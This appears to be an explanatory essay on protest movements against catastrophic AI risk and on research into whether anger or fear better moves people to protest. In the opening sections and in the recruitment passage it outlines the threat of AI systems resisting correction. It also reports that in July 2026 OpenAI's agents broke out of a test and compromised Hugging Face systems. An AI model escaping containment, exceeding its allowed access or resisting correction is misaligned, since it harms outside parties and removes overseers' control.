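# Anger, moral outrage and blame in activism against AI risk

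## Who is protesting against AI development, and where does anger come in?

Activists against AI risk campaign to slow, pause or stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence because they believe it could end in catastrophe. Their street protests began in 2023 with small pickets, and by 2026 a march in London or San Francisco could draw several hundred people. They have mainly warned that a future AI system might kill everyone. Some organisers now appeal to the anger of people who think that a handful of companies are wronging them.

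Campaigners use "catastrophic AI risk" to mean harm to whole societies or to the species. They worry about attacks that AI makes easier, and above all about losing control of a "superintelligence", a system more capable than people at nearly everything. Developers train AI systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet verify what goals the training has produced. A system with the wrong goal and enough ability might resist correction. Nobody has seen this happen on a catastrophic scale, so the argument relies on extrapolation from weaker systems. In a press release, PauseAI (2026), an international campaign group, quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence. That range is high compared with large surveys of AI researchers,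 which have produced median answers at or below 10 percent. But the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all signed a statement that AI poses a severe risk to humanity.

Campaigners say that companies whose leaders sign such a statement keep building because they are in a race. On this account, each frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models) expects a rival to take the lead if it stops alone, so it carries on even if all of them would prefer to stop together. Michaël Trazzi, who organises marches in San Francisco, told a crowd in July 2026 that the companies "can't stop the race, unless other people stop", as Financial Express (2026) reported. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had replied "I think so" in January when an interviewer raised a collective pause. The explanation matters for anger because nobody is obviously to blame for a race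 that no company can leave on its own, whereas executives can be blamed for a risk they choose to take.

### The groups

PauseAI has the widest reach. Joep Meindertsma started it in 2023 on a Discord chat server, and Maxime Fournes, a deep learning engineer, is now its chief executive. It is a federation of national groups, active in 17 countries by October 2026 according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reprint of a Guardian report. PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. It wants a binding international treaty that pauses work on the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers know how to make them safe. Its leaders see marches as a way to show politicians how many voters care, and they distance themselves from general anti-AI sentiment.

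PauseAI UK, which Joseph Miller directs, is a chapter of this federation. Despite its name, PauseAI US is a separate organisation, led by Holly Elmore. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, told the AI news site Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI if they accept its proposed solutions. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that he also insisted on bipartisan messaging because he does not want AI to divide Americans by party as climate change has. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

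That rule led to a breakaway group, Stop AI. Morgan (2026) reported in *Inside the AI resistance* that Guido Reichstadter, who had protested over climate change and abortion rights, met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and that the two bonded over the direct action that PauseAI rules out. Reichstadter came to San Francisco in 2024 and helped to found Stop AI, which favours civil resistance, meaning non-violent disruption that can lead to arrest. He wants the race towards general intelligence to stop immediately, and in September 2025 he held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic to demand this.

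Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, followed his example outside Google DeepMind in London and went on to lead Stop the AI Race. The group began with a single request, that the chief executive of every major AI company publicly promise to pause the development of frontier models if every other major company credibly does the same. This conditional pause would not require a company to stop until its rivals had made the same promise, so it is a smaller demand on an executive than PauseAI's treaty is on a government. In July 2026 the group was also calling for an international agreement that would include China, leave existing systems in use and move researchers towards narrower applications and safety work. Its marches are mild by the standards of civil resistance. *You should come to the AI protest*, an online invitation to a San Francisco march for stopping the race, promised a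 "fully legal and nonviolent" afternoon with a police escort throughout.

Two newer organisations start from present harms. Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain around the turn of 2026. It has about 300 members, mostly between 20 and 40, and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. Pull The Plug's *About Us* describes the group as non-violent and not anti-AI. The group opposes "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI" and wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. Unlike PauseAI, it advocates direct action, such as interrupting industry events. In the United States, climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched Irreplaceable in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to press for federal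 legislation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

ControlAI, a policy organisation, briefs legislators and develops proposals for governing frontier AI. This work does not require large numbers of people, but PauseAI argues that legislators will not act on such briefings until voters press them to. PauseAI and Stop AI have both condemned violence, and neither permits attacks like the one on the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

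### From pickets to marches

PauseAI and its partners called protests at seven locations in six countries for 21 October 2023. The invitation's title, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, suggests that earlier protests had been small. In May 2024, ahead of an AI summit in Seoul, PauseAI counted protests in 14 cities in 12 countries, but only about 20 people gathered in London, outside the government's science department, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). One of the group's leaders said at the time that they wanted PauseAI to be the "moderate base" for other organisations. A London protest in the summer of 2025 attracted only a few dozen people.

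Elmore has blamed temperament for the small numbers. She told a podcast that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Habit probably also played a part, since people worried about catastrophic risk had mostly sought influence from the inside, through research jobs at AI companies and posts in government and think tanks, and a march requires quite different skills.

The first march of several hundred people took place in London on 28 February 2026, when PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led them past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI announced "more than 300" marchers and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. The group's later review, *One year of PauseAI UK*, gives "around 300". Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* also gives an estimate of 300 at the peak, along with Pull the Plug's own total of 500 for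 the whole day, which includes people who came to the discussion afterwards.

A protest in San Francisco followed in March. Trazzi counted nearly 200 people marching from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. A participant cautioned in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that the record covers only protests about "AI safety", and that demonstrations against data centres or against AI on other grounds have presumably been larger. The participant also saw far more people sitting in Dolores Park that day than had marched.

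Reports differ on the size of the next San Francisco march, on 11 July. Financial Express reported about 400 protesters, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* cited the San Francisco Chronicle's figure of over 200. Both figures are higher than Trazzi's for the March protest. Students, AI workers and long-time residents took part, and their complaints ranged from extinction to job cuts and rising rents. Trazzi led them in chanting expletives at Altman and at Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

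Turnout in San Francisco then fell. On 17 September Stop the AI Race marched from OpenAI to Anthropic, next door to the Dreamforce technology conference, and on to City Hall, where it asked the city to declare a local AI state of emergency. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported "dozens" of protesters. Torrez's local television report, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), put the morning gathering at about two dozen. On 20 October Irreplaceable held "Freeze AI Now" rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. These were by far the most widespread of these events, but KQED found only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office.

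Turnout in London was better in the autumn. In November hundreds of people joined a PauseAI UK march for a pause in AI development, according to Yeni Safak, and Pull the Plug has called a national demonstration, the "March Against The Machines", for 5 December. The latest action in San Francisco is a one-man hunger strike outside Anthropic. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of his strike on 2 December.

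None of these figures rests on a published method of counting, and organisers have a reason to count generously. The events are also hard to compare because both London marches and the July march fell on a weekend, while the September and October rallies in San Francisco took place on a Thursday and a Tuesday. Weekday protests can still draw hundreds, as one did outside the London headquarters of Palantir, a data analysis company, on a Thursday that autumn. The drop after July is therefore weak evidence of a loss of interest. The record suggests that the movement can now gather a few hundred people on a good day, in cities where other causes gather many thousands.

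### Fear, anger and the open question

People feel fear when they face a danger they are not sure they can control, and it pushes them to escape or look for protection. Anger arises when people judge that someone has wrongly harmed them or something they care about, and it pushes them to confront whoever is responsible. Moral outrage is anger at someone seen as having broken a moral rule. People can feel it without having been harmed themselves, so it is the more likely form of anger when the catastrophe has not happened.

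Researchers define collective action as anything people do as members of a group to improve the group's situation, from signing a petition to blocking a door. Whether people take part depends partly on group efficacy, their belief that the group can solve its problem by acting together. Organisers can influence both fear and anger through their choice of frame, a way of presenting what is wrong, who is to blame and what should be done. For example, if a company trains a model it may not be able to control, a campaigner can present this as a danger (the model might kill us) or use the same facts to accuse the company of a wrong (it is gambling with our lives and never asked).

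The pause groups have mostly emphasized the danger of AI. Marchers in San Francisco in September chalked "Extinction is on the table" on the pavement, and marchers in London in November talked to a reporter about superintelligence and the end of humanity. But the case for using anger as well as fear goes back to at least 2023, when the writer Erik Hoel urged AI safety advocates to copy what had worked for climate activists, "basically panic, lobbying, and outrage".

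The London march in February combined the two appeals. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk. Outside Meta, the compère asked the crowd whether it trusted the technology companies with its jobs, its data and its children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time. A picture-book author had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". One marcher who had come because of extinction risk complained in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* that the day had felt like "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". The mixed coalition drew far more people than PauseAI's protest the previous summer, but grievance alone may not explain the increase. A second organisation also recruited for the march, which followed eight more months of alarming news, and the November march drew hundreds under PauseAI UK's own name.

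Recruitment figures from 2026 suggest that fear matters instead. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke out of a test and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI then doubled to about 100 a week. They reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that superintelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade", Formosa Deportiva reported. Frightening news can therefore attract volunteers, but Coxon's resignation was also a judgement on his employer, so it may have provoked anger as well as fear. Signing up also takes much less commitment than marching, and the San Francisco protest drew its two dozen people in that same month.

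The same person can also move between fear and anger. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender in London, joined Pull the Plug after a summer of growing alarm about catastrophic risk. For her first direct action, she filmed two fellow members interrupting a dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. They shouted that they "did not consent" to the industry's plans. Emma said she wanted to show people that they need not feel powerless and that they can make executives uncomfortable. Fear seems to have led her to join, but she then took part in accusing the industry, for a reason close to group efficacy.

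No published randomised experiment appears to have compared how anger at AI companies and fear of an AI catastrophe affect who turns up to protest. Any comparison has to rely on the psychology of the two emotions, campaigns against other industries, and polls and message tests on AI that don't measure protest attendance.

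## How does anger differ from fear, and can a future AI catastrophe provoke it?

Psychologists trace the difference between fear and anger to appraisals, the judgements people make about a situation, often instantly and without noticing. People judge who or what caused the event, whether it was fair and whether anyone can still change it. According to appraisal theory, these judgements determine which emotion follows, so two people can agree that something bad is happening while one is afraid and the other is furious.

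Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they differ mainly in how certain people feel about what is happening, how much control anyone has over it and who is responsible. *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006) draws on research that describes each emotion by these three dimensions and three others: how pleasant it is, how much attention the situation demands and how much effort it will take. Researchers had long sorted emotions mostly into pleasant and unpleasant ones and expected any unpleasant mood to make people gloomier about everything, and the paper reviews the evidence against this view.

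### From appraisal to action

Suppose a family's tap water begins to taste of solvent. They judge that this is bad for them, which is enough to cause an unpleasant emotion but does not determine which one. While they do not know what is in the water, where it comes from or how to avoid it, they are likely to feel fear. Then they learn that a factory upstream has been dumping waste to save money. Now they know the cause and that someone else is responsible, so they will feel anger if they also believe they can still do something about it, such as suing the factory or getting it closed.

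If a flood had washed the solvent into the river, the family would have only circumstances to blame and would more likely feel sad. If they had poured it down their own well, they would feel guilt or shame. The certainty behind anger is only about what happened and who did it, so the family can be furious with the factory without knowing whether anybody will fall ill.

Anger and fear both prepare people to act. Frijda, Kuipers and ter Schure, cited by Lerner and Tiedens, found that angry people want to change the situation and "move against" the person or obstacle responsible. Other researchers have found an urge to hurt the target. Fear prepares people to protect themselves, but does not reliably lead them to act. Mackie, Devos and Smith studied how people respond to groups other than their own. Among people who thought their own group was strong, the angrier they felt, the more they wanted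 to act against the other group. Fear did not make people want to act against the other group or move away from it. Campaigners therefore cannot assume that frightened people will either protest or withdraw.

Anger and blame also reinforce each other, and anger at one person can affect how people judge another. In mock court cases, participants whom researchers had made angry about something unrelated recommended harsher punishment for the defendant. Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock found that this happened only when the person who originally provoked the anger had gone unpunished. People who think that technology companies got away with earlier harms may therefore bring some anger with them when they hear about AI. This is a guess, because such laboratory studies measure judgements soon after the provocation, not years later.

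### Do angry people think the risk is lower?

The best-known experiments comparing fear and anger create a difficulty for campaigners because they link anger to optimism about risk. *Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) asked participants to choose between a health programme that would save a fixed number of people for certain and one that might save everyone or nobody. Fearful people leaned towards the certain option and angry people towards the gamble. In further studies, participants judged how likely various events were to happen to them, including a heart attack, gum problems and marriage to someone wealthy. Fearful people were pessimistic, while angry people were optimistic and gave estimates closer to those of happy people. The pattern held whether people were generally prone to the emotion or the researchers had just induced it. Angry people felt more certain and more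 in control, which helped to explain their optimism.

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) tested how the two emotions affected Americans' judgments of risk after a real catastrophe, the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a nationally representative sample of 973 people aged 13 to 88, fear increased estimates of risk and plans for precautions, while anger reduced both. Making participants angry about the attacks also changed their estimates of everyday risks, such as catching flu.

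A campaigner who makes people angry with OpenAI might leave them more willing to confront the company but less convinced that its work could end in disaster, which is a problem for a movement whose premise is that the risk is high. However, people can want to restrain an offender without expecting the worst. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that angry American participants supported tougher policies than fearful ones, although they thought further attacks less likely. Campaigning for a pause in AI development suits both frightened and angry people, because a pause is a precaution and getting one requires confronting powerful companies.

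Anger may not lower estimates of this particular risk. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's four studies with 780 Americans online, partly because some of the original results had only just met, or narrowly missed, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Angrier people were again more optimistic overall once the researchers controlled for fear and happiness. For bad events, however, angrier people were more pessimistic, as fearful people were. In the editorial recommendation that accompanied the replication, *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, Chambers (2024) therefore described the support for the theory as mixed. An AI catastrophe would be an extremely bad event, so Lerner and Keltner's finding may not apply to it.

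Lu and colleagues found that anger was associated with optimism only after adjusting for fear, which means comparing people who were equally fearful. In the raw data, angrier people were slightly less optimistic (a correlation of −0.15), and anger and fear were substantially correlated (0.54). People who join a protest may well be both angry and afraid, and these figures don't suggest that such people are complacent. The replication also measured only how emotional people generally are and did not repeat the original experiment that induced anger, so it doesn't show how an audience would respond if a campaigner made them angry.

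Lerner and Tiedens offer another solution, arguing that angry people are optimistic about themselves but not about the world. In one experiment, angry participants expected more traffic jams in Boston than sad participants did, and Lerner and Tiedens suspect that the angry participants also thought they were better than others at avoiding the jams. This distinction does not fit all the evidence, because an earlier study by Lerner and Keltner found that angry people gave lower estimates than fearful people of how many Americans die each year from causes such as strokes and floods. It is also hard to apply to extinction, which nobody could escape by being more capable than other people.

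Anger has a less debatable drawback for a cause with a complicated argument. Tiedens and Linton found that angry people relied more than worried people on the superficial cues of a message and paid less attention to the quality of its arguments. The case for catastrophic risk depends on several steps, from how developers train a system to why it might resist correction. An angry audience may accept the conclusion without following those steps, and may then be unable to respond when a company spokesman challenges one.

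### Does fear keep people from joining a revolt?

Fear might keep people at home because protest is itself risky. In an earlier experiment with opposition supporters in Zimbabwe, the political scientist Lauren Young found that a mildly frightening exercise made them less willing to dissent. She and her colleagues then looked for the mechanism in a laboratory, where they asked pairs of participants to play a game modelled on a revolt (Aldama, Sambrano and colleagues, 2023, *An Experimental Test of the Effects of Fear in a Coordination Game*).

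Each player decides whether to join. A player who stays out receives −c, the cost of living under the regime. A player who joins pays a cost θ, whose size she does not know exactly, and gains R only if her partner joins as well. If she puts the chance of that at p, joining pays when

pR − E[θ] > −c,

where E[θ] is the cost that she expects. Before she decides, she gets a private and imprecise signal of θ. Take R = 1 and c = 0.5. With the settings in the experiment, a player whose signal is exactly 1 should expect a cost of 1 and give her partner an even chance of joining. Joining is then worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, the same as staying out. A fully rational player joins when her signal is lower than 1 and stays out when it is higher.

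Fear could change this calculation by making a player expect a higher cost, think her partner less likely to join, or dislike the gamble more. To separate these explanations, the researchers had participants play five ordinary rounds, five rounds with a computer partner that always chose the best strategy, and five rounds in which they knew the true value of θ. The researchers also varied the size of the stakes. They randomly assigned each session to watch either a clip from a horror film or a video about the solar system, and they startled the horror groups with loud noises during three of the rounds.

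Across 32 sessions and 432 participants, most of them undergraduates, fear had no detectable effect on how often people joined the revolt in any of the three kinds of round. People who watched the horror clip rated their fear about half a point higher on a four-point scale, but an enzyme in their saliva that rises with stress did not increase significantly. The only sign of an effect was the opposite of what was predicted. When players knew the true cost and the stakes were high, the frightened ones became more willing to join. Aldama and colleagues suggest that people who find the status quo nearly as bad as a failed revolt may feel that they have nothing to lose. Someone who expects AI to kill her within the decade might feel the same way about being arrested at a protest.

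That last result came from one comparison among many, in a game where the choices were called "Action A" and "Action B" and the average payment was $16. The fear was also incidental, meaning that it came from something unrelated to the decision, whereas a person who fears superintelligence is afraid of the thing she would protest against. The researchers did not make anyone angry, so the experiment is no evidence that anger would have worked better.

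Fear may even have an advantage where the risk comes from other people. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, compared how fear and anger affect bets on random gambles and on what another person would do. Aldama and colleagues cite this work as a sign that fear can lead to riskier choices when people are uncertain about what others will do. Joining a march is partly a bet of this kind, because the experience depends on how many others turn up. The common belief that fear paralyses people is therefore too simple to settle whether fear discourages protest.

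### Which emotion changes people's views on policy?

*Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the comparison that AI campaigners would like to see. Some Americans watched a video, designed to cause fear, of desperate people trapped by wildfires in California. Others watched a video that also showed the devastation but explained who was to blame. The second video described how PG&E, a Californian power company, had started the fire by failing to replace ageing hooks on its electrical lines, and how the government had favoured corporations and failed to hold them to account. The first video mainly raised fear, while the other mainly raised anger.

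People who saw the anger video became more convinced that humans cause climate change. They also became more supportive of climate policies, including carbon taxes and policies that redistribute money, and of changes in their own lives, such as eating less meat. The fear video had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. *The Rise of Anger* (2026), a later paper from the same project, describes the result more cautiously, reporting that anger changes views on climate policy while fear has no detectable effect.

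The design leaves open how much of this was due to anger. Viewers of the second video also learned that a company had caused the disaster and that the authorities had let it off, and either fact might change someone's mind about policy without any strong feeling. Finding that one effect is significant and another is not also does not prove that the two differ, and Algan and colleagues marked the 2025 version as an incomplete draft. Even without knowing the exact cause, campaigners can learn from the result that adding a culprit did more than describing a danger alone, which did little.

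The anger that such messages cause can also change people's views on unrelated issues. In a separate experiment in November 2024, Algan and colleagues showed part of a nationally representative sample of 3,800 people videos of wildfires that emphasized corrupt government and corporate greed. Those who saw the videos became more supportive of trade protection, redistribution and restrictions on immigration. A group that makes its audience angry about AI might also shift that audience's views on issues where the group has no position and its supporters disagree with one another.

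In a 2026 British study, 418 people rated how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment, from 0 to 100. Those who were more afraid supported climate policies more, and those who felt more dread supported them less. Anger had no detectable link to support. The researchers suggest that dread is a more intense kind of fear, which would mean that too frightening a message can make people turn away from the problem.

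The same participants could also do a dull task, ticking certain numbers on page after page, to have trees planted. The ten emotions together did not predict how many pages people completed. Only anger had an individually significant link to completing more pages, but this is weak evidence because ten emotions were tested and the model as a whole was not significant. If the link is not due to chance, fear may go with agreeing to a policy and anger with making an effort.

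The British study measured emotions without changing them, so fear may not have caused the support. All the emotions together explained only about 5 percent of the differences in support. Fear and dread are also so similar that their opposite effects could be an accident of separating them statistically. The most important difference from the American experiment is probably the target of the anger. The British participants reported how angry they felt in general, possibly about unrelated things, while Algan and colleagues gave people somebody to be angry with.

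Other climate research suggests that the answer depends on the policy. *Emotional signatures of climate policy support* (Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues) used several nationally representative surveys of American adults and found that fear was most closely associated with support for regulation, hope with support for proactive policies, and guilt with support for policies that would cost people money themselves. A ban on training more powerful AI models is regulation, so this is another point in favour of fear. Gunay, Melek and colleagues (2024) induced fear, anger or sadness in a survey experiment with 1,330 people in the United Kingdom and found that sadness increased support for early warning systems for disasters. None of this research measured whether people attended protests, and support for a policy is a poor substitute because most people who favour a policy never march for it.

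### Can people be angry about a catastrophe that has not happened?

An AI catastrophe seems likely to provoke fear. Research on risk perception has found that people worry most about hazards that seem poorly understood, and about those that they cannot control and could kill many people at once. Lerner and Tiedens point out that these features correspond to the low certainty and low control behind fear. Superintelligence has all of them, so campaigners who simply describe what they believe will tend to frighten people. To make people angry, campaigners have to identify something that somebody has done wrong, which is harder when the harm is in the future, may never happen and would come from a machine.

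An angry person normally believes that an offence has already taken place. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so campaigners have no victims to point to. But people also get angry at those who endanger them without hurting them. A driver who speeds past a school has done something wrong even if he hits no one, and parents who shout at him are reacting to the danger he chose to create. A company similarly creates a danger when it decides to train an AI system that it may be unable to control. It has already made that decision, and it usually announces the result. Groups such as Pull the Plug can provoke anger more easily because they start with harms that people can already see.

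People can be angry about a risk without being sure that it will end in disaster. The parents at the school are angry at the driver without knowing that the driver will kill a child. But they all believe that a speeding car can kill, and many people do not believe this about AI. Expert estimates of the danger differ widely, so a company can reply that its critics are speculating, and a listener who accepts that reply has nothing to be angry about. Campaigners therefore still need warnings to convince people that the risk is real before they can accuse anyone of imposing it. If anger then lowers people's estimate of the risk, as it did after September 2001, campaigners may have to convince them again.

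A more serious problem is that people may be less outraged by a machine than by a person. In research published in 2023, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues compared reactions to sex discrimination in hiring by humans and by algorithms. Across eight studies, people were less outraged by the algorithm. They did not think it was prejudiced, and prejudice was much of what made the human's behaviour offensive. Being less outraged, they were also less inclined to find the company that had chosen to use the algorithm responsible or legally liable.

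If the same holds for catastrophic risk, the usual way of talking about it discourages anger. A campaigner who warns that "AI might kill us all" blames the machine, and people may see no point in resenting a machine. In July 2026, many accounts of the attack on Hugging Face described OpenAI's agents as "breaking out" of a test, though they could equally have said that OpenAI failed to contain its test. The comparison with hiring is not exact, since a discriminating employer offends through prejudice and an AI company would offend through recklessness, which people might find easier than prejudice to see behind a machine. But Bigman's results suggest that people will not automatically direct their outrage at a system's makers.

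Blaming the race weakens anger in a similar way, because people tend to feel sad about a harm they attribute to circumstances. Campaigners who want a treaty have good reason to talk about the race, but doing so will probably leave some listeners resigned instead of angry, unless the campaigners also argue that the companies had a choice.

Peter Sandman, an American consultant on risk communication, has a formula that helps to explain why people might be angry all the same. He proposed in the 1980s that

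risk = hazard + outrage.

He uses "hazard" to mean what a technical expert would calculate, which is roughly how bad the harm is multiplied by how likely it is. "Outrage" covers the other reasons people object to a risk. They object more to a risk imposed on them than to one they choose, so a skier accepts a chance of dying that she would never accept from a chemical plant next door. They also object more if others control the risk, if one group benefits while another bears the danger, and if they do not trust those in charge.

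Frontier AI has most of these features. A few companies decide how much danger to create, their owners stand to profit, and everyone else shares the risk without having agreed to it. Members of Pull the Plug were objecting to this when they shouted at an Nvidia executive that they "did not consent". The movement's members believe that the hazard is high and that most people are not upset enough. Sandman advises communicators to increase outrage in such cases, and to reduce it when people are upset about a small hazard.

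The formula is a rule of thumb, though, and nobody can actually add the two quantities. Sandman also uses "outrage" more broadly than psychologists use "moral outrage". His list includes dread and unfamiliarity, which lead to fear according to appraisal theory. A person who scores AI highly on every item might be afraid, angry or both. Only the items about consent, fairness and trust clearly indicate anger.

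### The same facts as a hazard and as a wrong

Campaigners can influence these appraisals by the way they put a sentence together. Here is a short statement about AI as a hazard:

"Advanced AI poses a severe risk to humanity, as the heads of leading companies acknowledge. No one can reliably check what goals a system has picked up in training. More capable systems are on the way, and the public has had no say. An international agreement could reduce the danger, if it comes in time."

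The next version uses the same facts to describe a wrong:

"The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a statement that AI poses a severe risk to humanity. They cannot reliably check what goals their systems have picked up in training, yet they are building more capable ones without ever having asked the public. Governments can agree to stop them."

| Hazard version | Appraisal it encourages | Wrong version | Appraisal it encourages |
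|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI poses a severe risk" | A threat with no human author | "The chief executives … have signed a statement" | Known people understood the danger |
| "There is no reliable way to check" | Uncertainty | "They cannot reliably check" | Someone is responsible for the uncertainty |
| "More capable systems are on the way" | Events are outside anyone's control | "They are building more capable ones anyway" | Others control events and chose this course |
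| "The public has had no say" | Powerlessness | "They never asked the public" | Unfair treatment |
| "Could reduce the danger, if it comes in time" | Doubtful control | "Governments can agree to stop them" | The situation can still change |

The second version should provoke more anger, mainly because the subjects of its sentences are people instead of things. It names those responsible and presents them as having a choice. The last sentence also matters, because people who see an offender but no way to stop him may lose the sense of control that goes with anger. These are predictions from appraisal theory, and a reader's reaction would also depend on what she already thinks of technology companies.

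An AI company would object most to the word "anyway". Its executives could say that they signed the statement because they take the risk seriously, and that they carry on because of the race. A listener who accepts this no longer blames them. Someone who wants to keep that listener angry has to answer the defence, for example by asking why the company will not promise to stop if its rivals do.

The second version also keeps much of the first's fear, because it still describes a severe risk to humanity. Readers who believe that claim have reason to fear the danger and to be angry with those creating it. If they don't believe it, they may still resent the companies for ignoring the public, but they have no reason to accuse them of risking people's lives.

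## What moves people from a grievance to a protest?

Most people who have a grievance never protest about it. In a 1949 study of the American army, Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues found that military policemen, who waited a long time for promotion, were more satisfied than airmen, who got it quickly. The policemen did not compare themselves with airmen, so they did not feel deprived. Psychologists concluded that people's circumstances matter less than whether they feel unfairly treated compared with someone else. Critics in the 1970s replied that almost every society contains injustice, so injustice alone cannot explain why people protest in one place and not another. They thought protest depended on organisation, resources and a realistic chance of winning. Social identity theorists added that people act for groups they feel part of.

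### Injustice, efficacy and identity

The social identity model of collective action (SIMCA) combines these explanations. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) tested the model using 182 samples from earlier research, 65 on injustice, 53 on group efficacy and 64 on identity. Injustice meant either judging that one's group is treated unfairly or feeling an emotion about it, such as anger. Identity meant how strongly people saw themselves as members of the group and felt attached to it. The outcome was support for protest, willingness to take part or actual participation.

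The average correlation with collective action was 0.35 for injustice, 0.34 for efficacy and 0.38 for identity. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Psychologists conventionally call 0.3 medium-sized. The results varied widely between samples. In one, people who perceived more injustice were less inclined to act (−0.28), while in another the correlation between injustice and action was 0.73.

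According to SIMCA, identity leads to action directly, and also indirectly by making people more sensitive to injustice and more confident in their group. Van Zomeren and his colleagues estimated these paths from 27 samples, with 3,084 participants, in which researchers had measured everything at once. The direct path from identity to action was 0.21. Identity also had a path of 0.26 to injustice and 0.19 to efficacy, and each of those had a path of 0.28 to action. Multiplying along each route and adding the results gives

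0.21 + (0.26 × 0.28) + (0.19 × 0.28) ≈ 0.34,

which is the correlation between identity and action in these samples. More than a third of the link between identity and action therefore ran through injustice and efficacy.

People who felt an injustice were more likely to act than people who only judged that one existed. The average correlation with action was 0.49 for emotional measures of injustice and 0.34 for measures of judgement alone. Someone who agrees that AI companies are behaving unfairly but feels nothing about it is therefore a weaker prospect for an organiser than someone who is furious. This is also a reason to prefer accusations that stir feeling to ones that people merely agree with. But the emotional measures covered anger, resentment and dissatisfaction, not fear, so the gap does not show that anger mobilises people better than fear.

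Identification with a movement, which researchers call politicised identity, correlated more strongly with action (0.43) than identification with a disadvantaged group in general (0.34). For example, women who identify with the feminist movement should be more willing to act for women than those who simply identify as women.

### Is the AI race a new grievance or an old one?

The SIMCA paper also distinguished two kinds of disadvantage. Incidental disadvantage comes from a particular event or decision, such as a new tax, a rise in tuition fees or a planned factory nearby. Structural disadvantage comes from a group's lasting position in society, as with discrimination against women, gay people or ethnic minorities. Injustice correlated with action at 0.41 for incidental disadvantage but only 0.28 for structural disadvantage. For efficacy the figures were 0.39 and 0.25. Identity predicted action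 about equally well for both (0.40 and 0.39).

Van Zomeren and colleagues suggest that people adapt to a disadvantage they have always lived with and may come to see it as natural, whereas a new one still provokes anger. A single decision is easier to reverse than a social order that powerful groups defend. The evidence for the contrast is weaker for efficacy, where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers controlled for study type. Many of the incidental cases also involved students, farmers or workers, who already had colleagues to organise with.

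The AI race has features of both incidental and structural grievances. It is incidental in that it is recent, a few companies drive it by their own decisions, and a pause could in principle stop it without changing the rest of society. But the companies are also rich and powerful, and they would keep competing under different executives. Pull the Plug's complaint about who controls AI is structural, while PauseAI's demand concerns one activity that developers could stop.

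Nobody can infer from these samples alone whether the pattern carries over to AI. If it does, anger should be more useful against a specific decision, such as a company's plan to train a new model or build a data centre in a particular town, than against the power of the technology industry in general. Delay may also weaken the effect of anger, because people who have used AI at work for ten years may see the companies' power as unchangeable, even if they still think it unfair.

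### Does the group come before the anger?

SIMCA begins with an existing identity. A student who feels close to other students gets angry when the government raises their fees, and believes that together they can resist. Few people who worry about superintelligence have a group like this to start from. In the encapsulated model of social identity in collective action, or EMSICA, the identity forms later. People are outraged by something and believe that it can change, and then they find others who feel the same way. Their shared reaction becomes the basis of a new group identity, which leads them to act.

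*Social Identities Facilitate and Encapsulate Action-Relevant Constructs* (Thomas, Mavor and McGarty, 2012) compared the two models using questionnaires from 305 people, including travellers at an Australian airport and psychology students. The questionnaire briefly described Water for Life, a United Nations campaign for safe drinking water, and asked participants whether they supported its aims. Participants then rated how outraged they were, how strongly they identified with the campaign's supporters, how much they believed it could succeed, and how willing they were to sign a petition or attend a rally. Both models fitted the answers well, and neither was clearly better.

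The strictest version of EMSICA, in which outrage and efficacy influence action only through identity, did not fit the data well, so Thomas and colleagues had to add a direct path from outrage to action. This means that among people who identified equally with the campaign, those who were more outraged were still more willing to act for it. However, participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so we can't tell from a good statistical fit which reaction came first.

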